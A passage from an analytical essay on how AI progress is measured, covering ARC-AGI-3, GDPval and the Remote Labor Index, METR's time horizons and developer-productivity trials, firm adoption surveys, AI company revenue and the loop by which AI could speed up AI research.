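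The harness may again explain some of this. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing up bottles from five out of ten attempts to ten out of ten, with no change to the model. Progress is also fast. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 on the humanoid test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0.

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are good at cases similar to their training data but don't reliably learn rules that apply to everything. In one of his early experiments, a network learned to copy even numbers written in binary but failed on odd ones, because it had never seen a 1 in the last position. A person learns the rule "copy whatever is there", in which a variable can stand for any number. Marcus therefore favours combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and expects systems without them to stay unreliable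 in unfamiliar situations.

Marcus regards Astra's notes on s5i5 as "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because the model tracked the game with explicit symbols and rules. The notes support his view that symbols help. But if a neural network learned to write the notation for itself, they count against a stronger version of that view, which holds that developers must build in the machinery for symbols by hand. OpenAI has published too little about how Astra works to be sure whether this happened. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is.

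### Why the tests fell so fast

The private games are the best evidence that models have learned to learn. *Schema* (2026) reports that 110 of the 135 games are not available for general use, so a company can't simply train on the answers. Under the same minimal harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. With its memory intact, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result "a meaningful step change".

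Companies could still have trained on many similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Claude Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. The contrast is based on very few games, and the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

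A model that had practised on similar games would still have a useful ability, but it would get less credit for that ability under Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes inside the game, not the model's earlier practice or its computation between moves. Astra's cheapest run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game.

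It is also possible that the tests never quite captured what Chollet meant. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If the first two measured a general ability to learn, a model that does so well on them should not do so badly on the third. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3, however, understated models' ability to learn, because the harness did not preserve their reasoning and the grid format kept a model from inferring rules that it could infer from text. The contrast in the spring between "humans 100%" and "AI below 1%" therefore greatly exaggerated the gap in learning ability.

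Within its limits, the test provides strong evidence of a real gain. By late 2026 the best models could work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar game with less trial and error than most people. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this amounts to AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Researchers could use Mitchell's method to test the ability further by changing one rule halfway through a game that both people and models have mastered, then comparing how many extra actions each needs to recover.

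## Tests on paid and open-ended work

A computer can grade most of the tests in use, from coding problems to ARC-AGI-3. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the tasks in such tests are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while much of what people do at work is none of these. Developers also use automatic grading to train models, by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that score well. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Computer-graded tests may therefore favour the kinds of work that models have practised most.

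One alternative is to give AI whole jobs that people have done for pay and ask people to judge the results. This would also test something users rarely try, since people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task, according to polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and comes with full instructions and any files needed. Another professional from the same occupation compares the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

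The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index a month later. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including videos, architectural plans and small computer games. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. The AI gets the client's original brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's.

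| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts' accounts of their own work | Completed freelance projects |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators |
| Success | The judge prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | A reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |
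| Later results | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025), 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025) |

All of these results predate the much stronger models of summer and autumn 2026, so the low Remote Labor Index scores are not evidence that current models would still fail almost every project.

### Why the success rates differ so much

The success criteria explain little of the difference, since both tests compare the AI with a paid human and count equally good work as a success. The length of the tasks could explain more. An average freelance project takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. If each project consisted of four such tasks and the client accepted it only when all four were good, an AI that succeeded at 47.6% of GDPval tasks would complete 0.476⁴, or about 5%, of projects.

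But this explanation doesn't fit the later results. At GPT-5.2's success rate of 70.9%, the same calculation gives 25%, yet Claude Opus 4.5, released within weeks of GPT-5.2, scored less than 4%. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce as text or code. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, and an AI that can't see or hear its own work properly won't notice what is wrong with it. METR (2026) reported a similar weakness in a January note on the limits of time horizons. Time horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but those for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception.

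The instructions differ too. GDPval's were meant to include everything the AI would need, whereas a freelancer's brief was written for a person who could ask questions. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened its GDPval instructions by leaving out some of the context.

Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI could do. The freelance market covers work that a client can hand over to a stranger, and GDPval covers work that fits into a single written request. Both leave out most meetings, negotiations and responsibility for what happens afterwards. The price of a job also doesn't show how hard the job is for AI. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's earlier benchmark of paid freelance programming, a task's pay did not correlate with how often a model succeeded at it. According to METR's note, a correlation was expected because pay should roughly track an engineer's hours, and the reason for its absence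 was still unclear.

### What small samples and human judges cost

Human judging is expensive, which keeps the samples small. Manus's score of 2.5% on 240 projects is six successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5%. Claude Opus 4.5's 3.75% is nine successes, so it may not be better than Manus. OpenAI's published GDPval scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either way. That is precise enough to show that models improved between 2025 and 2026, but the subset has only five tasks per occupation, too few to show whether AI is better at accounting than at nursing.

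Judges also disagree, and pairs of GDPval's human experts agreed only 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, two judges would agree that often if each picked the better piece of work 82% of the time and erred at random otherwise. Such errors pull every score towards 50%. For example, a model whose work was actually better in 20% of cases would appear to win 31%. Adding more judges to each task would reduce the problem but make the test even more expensive.

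Averaging experts' judgments doesn't remove the tastes they share. If most experts are impressed by good formatting, a polished report with a serious mistake may beat a plain, correct one. Comparing two finished pieces also doesn't measure how long a user would have spent finding the mistake.

### A few long projects examined closely

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues proposed in 2026 to supplement benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluations. In these tests, researchers forgo large samples and instead give an agent a long, messy task in the real world and study closely what it does. The group argues that benchmarks remain important but can overstate what AI does in use, because their tasks are precisely specified and easy to train for. They argue that benchmarks can also understate it, because testers run models on small budgets and a trivial obstacle, such as a website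 that blocks automated visitors, can lead to a task being scored as a complete failure. In the group's first open-world evaluation, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one human intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable.

This is a good argument, especially for the second kind of error. If an agent fails because of a login page, someone reading its record can see that the failure has nothing to do with programming and help it past the page so it can continue, whereas an automatic grader would give it a zero. Epoch AI expects more tests of this type, in the form of repeated case studies, and gives the example of Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates.

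Kirgis and colleagues applied the approach to AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

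This is useful evidence that engineering and research judgment are separate abilities, which a single success rate would have hidden. But it is weak evidence of how often agents fail, because a system whose work the authors would accept half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The authors had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have judged approaches unlike their own too harshly. Most papers submitted to NeurIPS are rejected too, and without knowing how the same judges would rate another competent researcher's attempt, it is hard to say how far below human researchers the agents fell. Newer models have since overtaken both of those tested, a recurring problem with evaluations that take months to carry out and write up.

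### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tries to measure judgment with more tasks than a case study allows. In one test, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. The task is realistic because designing evaluations is the researchers' own job, and they know what a useful one looks like. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar.

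These two findings are compatible if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. For instance, a design might be coherent and feasible but measure something METR already knows how to measure. The improvement over a year is a sign of progress, but the scale has no units, so forecasters can't extrapolate from it to predict when a model's designs will be worth using.

In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had probably used the same material two months earlier, when its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a set of human-rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation as one of five tasks (METR, 2026). Such a test compares a model's scores with other people's opinions, so a model would lose points for noticing a flaw that the raters had missed. The test therefore works better for models that are clearly worse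 than the raters than for models that might be better.

Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can avoid the problem of small samples because their staff give agents real tasks all day. In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart of success rates for tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier read the session records, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence that the agent had succeeded or failed. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

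Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the measured success rate a lot. If the classifier can't judge 30 of 100 tasks and the agent succeeds at 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Errors in AI-generated research code are often hard to see. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's researchers complain that work which appears finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A classifier that reads the same record may also miss those mistakes.

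In September, tasks also counted as successful if a researcher had stepped in. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. For its November update, OpenAI revised its methods and reported tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

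The kind of work mattered more than its length. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The other figures come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
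| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Broader categories look less uneven. TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. It covers a single period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

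### Naam's comparison with the benchmark charts

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses both companies' data to test the well-known charts. His 80% horizons are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because it depends on several choices.

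The choice of 80% over 50% makes a large difference. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough calculation, which uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the approximate middles of the shorter and longer ranges and draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
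| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

METR estimates that the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which is 18 times the October value in the table. The gap at 50% is therefore about half the gap Naam found at 80%. The October curve is flatter than METR's, so success depends less on task length, as one would expect from a mixture of very different kinds of work. Agents fail at some ten-minute jobs because of the kind of job, and these failures keep the 80% horizon short however well the agents handle longer tasks.

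The implied 80% horizons are extrapolations far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data used here. The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure for other problems. But Naam is right to report the 80% horizon for deciding which tasks a researcher can hand over without checking closely. The 50% horizon matters more to someone who can quickly recognise a failure and do the job another way.

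### How experts' speed and unclear requests affect the gap

Specialists may be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR times. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at 50% success to less than a factor of two. If specialists are only three times as fast, the gap is still sixfold at 50% and elevenfold at 80%.

The correction also assumes that the companies' task lengths are the times experts would take. At OpenAI, an AI classifier estimated the lengths, and nobody timed a person doing the work. If the classifier estimated times for an ordinary programmer, its lengths are already comparable with METR's and need no correction. METR's own times are uncertain too, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed. OpenAI could easily check its estimates by timing a few researchers on some of the delegated tasks.

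Impossible or unclear requests also lower the measured horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a busy researcher may ask for something that can't be done or forget to mention an important file. If 10% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to agents were impossible as written, dividing the October success rates by 0.9 to correct for this would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 minutes and the 50% horizon from about 2.2 hours to 3 hours.

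Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He doesn't describe Google's nine minutes as adjusted, so the difference between the companies is not good evidence that OpenAI's agents are better. Adjusting for ambiguity is also debatable because, although impossible requests don't measure an agent's ability, vague ones might. A good colleague often works out what a vague request means or asks for clarification.

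### Task selection and the growth of the gap

Both sides of the comparison use selected tasks. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and according to iXBT, the company has warned that their choices may have changed as the models improved.

Such changes can raise the average success rate even if agents don't improve. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve code for running finished models. If monitoring rises from a fifth of the tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 36% to 52%. It is just as plausible that changes in the tasks hide progress. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder problems of the same length, and the success rate will then rise more slowly than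 the agent's ability. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from changes in ability by rerunning old requests with new models, at least where it has kept the code as it was at the time.

Selection matters most for Naam's claim that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart predicts. A growing gap is a much stronger objection to the forecasts than a constant one, because the delay it implies keeps getting longer. A constant 33-fold gap, for example, would delay the forecasts by only about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

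But the choice of success rate matters here too. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon doubles in about five months, while the 80% horizon takes about 19. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same seven months, compared with the 3.8-fold increase that METR's pace would have produced. So progress on real tasks was probably slower than METR's chart suggests, but much of the dramatic slowdown Naam describes may come from the short, awkward jobs that agents still fail.

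## Effects on productivity, firms and jobs

A task that an agent fails can hold up all the work around it, so success rates on separate tasks are a poor guide to how much more people will produce. Sceptics therefore often judge AI by its wider effects, such as changes in firms' output or hiring. The commentator Richard Hanania, who counts himself among them, says that people who think AI is a normal technology look at market indicators, while people who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or destroy the world listen to those who work in the industry.

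### Why one slow task limits the whole job

A capable model has an economic effect only after a firm adopts it, reorganises work to suit it and checks what it produces. Even then, the tasks that AI can't do take as long as before.

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes 60% of it ten times faster. Six of the hours shrink to 36 minutes, but the other four don't change, so the job takes 4.6 hours and is only about 2.2 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the job by a factor *s*,

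speed-up of the whole job = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even infinitely fast AI would make this job only 2.5 times faster, and an hour spent checking the AI's work would reduce the original speedup from 2.2 times to 1.8 times. Raising AI's share of the job from 60% to 90% helps more, making the whole job 5.3 times faster at the same tenfold speed. Economic effects can therefore stay modest for years and then grow quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks.

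The formula assumes that people keep doing the same job. In practice, they may drop some of the slow parts or do more of whatever has become faster.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. The 246 tasks they completed took two hours on average.

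In a trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting savings of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. This is a good reason to distrust productivity estimates based on users' impressions, including those from AI laboratories' staff.

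Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their code very well, and their projects averaged more than a million lines. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that AI might have sped up a beginner working on a small new project.

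METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

The sample had also become hard to interpret. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

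Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to 12 minutes each but doesn't help with the rest. AI reduces the total time by 40%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks AI speeds up, the measured saving would be only 13%.

Some of this may have affected the 2025 trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding tasks back from the study when they felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

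Time had also become hard to record, because some programmers worked on another task while an agent ran. Someone who supervises two agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task records two hours of work.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the new data as suggesting that recent models "cause material acceleration". METR is more cautious in the full write-up, where it thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR could avoid the withheld tasks by assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI, but even more people would probably refuse to take part. Finding a fair comparison group gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

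### One company's attempt to double its output

Studies that use company records avoid the problem of recruitment but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and colleagues normally review it before merging it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

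By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the goal. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods found average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. It is still unclear how much of the well-established rise in pull requests was due to AI.

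The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because AI often writes longer code for the same job. It is more convincing that output began to rise when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target, and that extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase.

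Review became the bottleneck, as each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left comments less often. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure would miss many faults that take longer to appear. In a survey of other programmers described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

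The gain from starting to use AI was about 44% in projects created since 2022, but only 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. This fits METR's 2025 result, which also came from large, mature projects. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable setting, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

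### More code than software

Merged code still has to be released before anyone can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. It found that the gains from AI tools shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing software.

| Output per developer | With AI, compared with without |
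|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures are for developers who combine autocomplete with agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own. Commits rise by about 40% for developers who use only autocomplete.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort *H*, the result of one stage is

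*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI-assisted output that enters the stage. If both start at 1, doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21%. Making *A* ten times larger raises it by 26%, and so does making it infinite. Further gains require more people or AI that can do the human part too.

The number of releases may understate progress, since one release can contain many more features than another. But Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies make for their own use, so the total benefit could be larger.

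An earlier estimate suggests that gains across all programmers were smaller still. Researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code in work by 160,000 developers. According to the abstract of *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the US, and this has raised online code contributions by 3.6%.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function, so older and newer results are not comparable. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December to May under the new wording. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not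 Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share reached 24.6% in October.

The next result was slightly lower, at 24.2%, but the Bureau had changed the question again. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. In the same survey, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, but the fall to 24.2% is not good evidence that firms are abandoning AI.

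Observers have misread this survey before. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) recalls a 2025 chart that appeared to show large firms using AI less. His updated chart shows that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more. The paper also finds that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the survey over that period, according to the National Academies, so the results could be biased if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

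Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. In a survey of small-business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

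Adoption rates also don't show how little some people use AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, they would gain 1.5 hours' worth of work, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. The executives expect it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is noticeable but far from transformative.

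### Jobs and young workers

The same executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%. The Tribune reports that among the small businesses that used AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% said it had not changed their workforce, 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added them.

Small average effects could hide larger ones for particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations. In the first edition, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to that of less exposed workers.

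This doesn't contradict the surveys. A firm that hires fewer graduates may never lay anyone off, and its executives may not think of this as an effect of AI. But the timing makes it hard to attribute the fall to AI alone, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks that affect a whole firm, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule out a shock that mainly affects a firm's junior programmers. The fall also began well before agents could do much programming alone.

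### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects like these to build up over decades. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

They start by distinguishing AI methods, the products companies make with them, and the use of those products. Each advances at its own pace, so a better model doesn't automatically lead to a useful product, or to wide use of that product once it exists. Demirer and colleagues' results support this premise, since the gains shrink between the code and its users.

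They also argue that users should and will be slow to trust AI where mistakes could do serious harm. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. Developers can discover many such failures only through real use, which limits how fast they can improve a product. This argument is strong for medicine and driving but weaker for software, where He and colleagues' company handed much of its checking to AI within months.

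Organisations are slow to adapt to new technology even when it works. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them, which took decades. The small firms that use AI without integrating it may be at a similar stage. But firms don't have to rewire their buildings to use AI, and the software company approached its target in ten months. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, so new companies might replace old ones before the old ones reorganise.

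Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, and more of their work to consist of instructing and supervising it. Their essay explains present conditions well, but its long-term forecast of gradual change depends heavily on people limiting what they let AI do. Current data can't test whether they will do so with much more capable systems. If AI also took over the supervision, the slowest remaining task would disappear.

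### What economic data would miss

Those who expect faster change reply that economic data lag and would not show a rapid change inside a few AI companies. The Census survey draws on 1.2 million businesses and records only whether each one uses AI. An AI company that already answers "yes" could automate all its research without changing the result.

This is correct, and there is some evidence of such a change. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. But the reply only explains why a rapid change might not appear in economic data. Evidence that one is happening still has to come from inside the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that better models would still have to spread through the economy.

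### AI companies' revenue

Revenue figures are available sooner than productivity data and show that customers value AI enough to pay for it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and grew at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing.

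The growth rate of companies' combined revenue can rise even if no single company's growth rate does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total. Todd points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly in this situation.

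A more recent figure is much weaker. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that AI spending by businesses in its data rose by 1.65% in October. At that rate, spending would grow by about 22% in a year. Eightfold growth in a year would require about 19% a month. One month of data from one finance company's customers can't establish a slowdown, and revenue from consumers could grow differently.

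Spending also understates growth in use when prices fall. Ramp found that the average price of processing a given amount of text with AI fell by 21% in a month. If this applied to all the spending, use grew by about 29%. Some of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models, and the extra use may not have produced anything valuable.

AI revenue also comes from a narrow part of the economy. Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these are investor-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm spends about $16 per employee a month. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but the share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Companies can often use cheap models for that kind of work,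 so AI could spread widely through ordinary businesses without adding much to the leading AI companies' revenue.

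## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products, so AI could speed up AI research well before it changes the rest of the economy. Fast and slow forecasts differ largely over how big this effect is and whether the faster research will produce AI that speeds up research even more. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress progress that would take many years at the present pace into months.

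### The loop and its break-even point

Better models let researchers get more done with the same staff and computing power, and the extra research leads to better models. But each further gain takes more work than the last.

A simple formula shows which effect wins. Let *A* be how efficiently a company's methods turn computing power into capability, and *H* the staff and computing power it puts into research. Suppose that AI's help makes the amount of research proportional to *H* × *A*^*e*, and that the research needed for each further percentage gain is proportional to *A*^*d*. The yearly percentage growth of *A* is then proportional to

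*H* × *A*^(*e* − *d*)

The strength of the loop is *r* = *e*/*d*. If *H* stays constant, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, holds steady when it is 1, and slows down when it is below 1.

For example, suppose each doubling of *A* doubles the work that the next gain requires, so *d* is 1. If each doubling also lets the company do 2.4 times as much research, *r* is about 1.3, and progress rises to 1.2 times its original pace after one doubling and 1.44 times after two. If each doubling lets the company do only 1.4 times as much research, *r* is about 0.5, and progress falls to 70% of its original pace after one doubling and 49% after two.

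In the second case, the company could still keep up its pace by raising *H* by 43% with each doubling. A steady or even rising pace therefore doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because growing budgets may be making up the difference.

Several bottlenecks could keep *e* low. Experiments need computing power, and faster researchers compete for the same chips. If research depended equally on labour and computing power, doubling the labour alone would raise output by about 41%. Some experiments also take a fixed time, so writing the code faster doesn't shorten a six-week training run. Someone also has to judge which experiments are worth running, and tests by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this is harder for agents than the engineering.

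### Indicators from weak to strong

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest common indicator. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But an engineer who used to write 100 lines and now writes 20 while Claude writes the other 80 produces the same amount of code as before.

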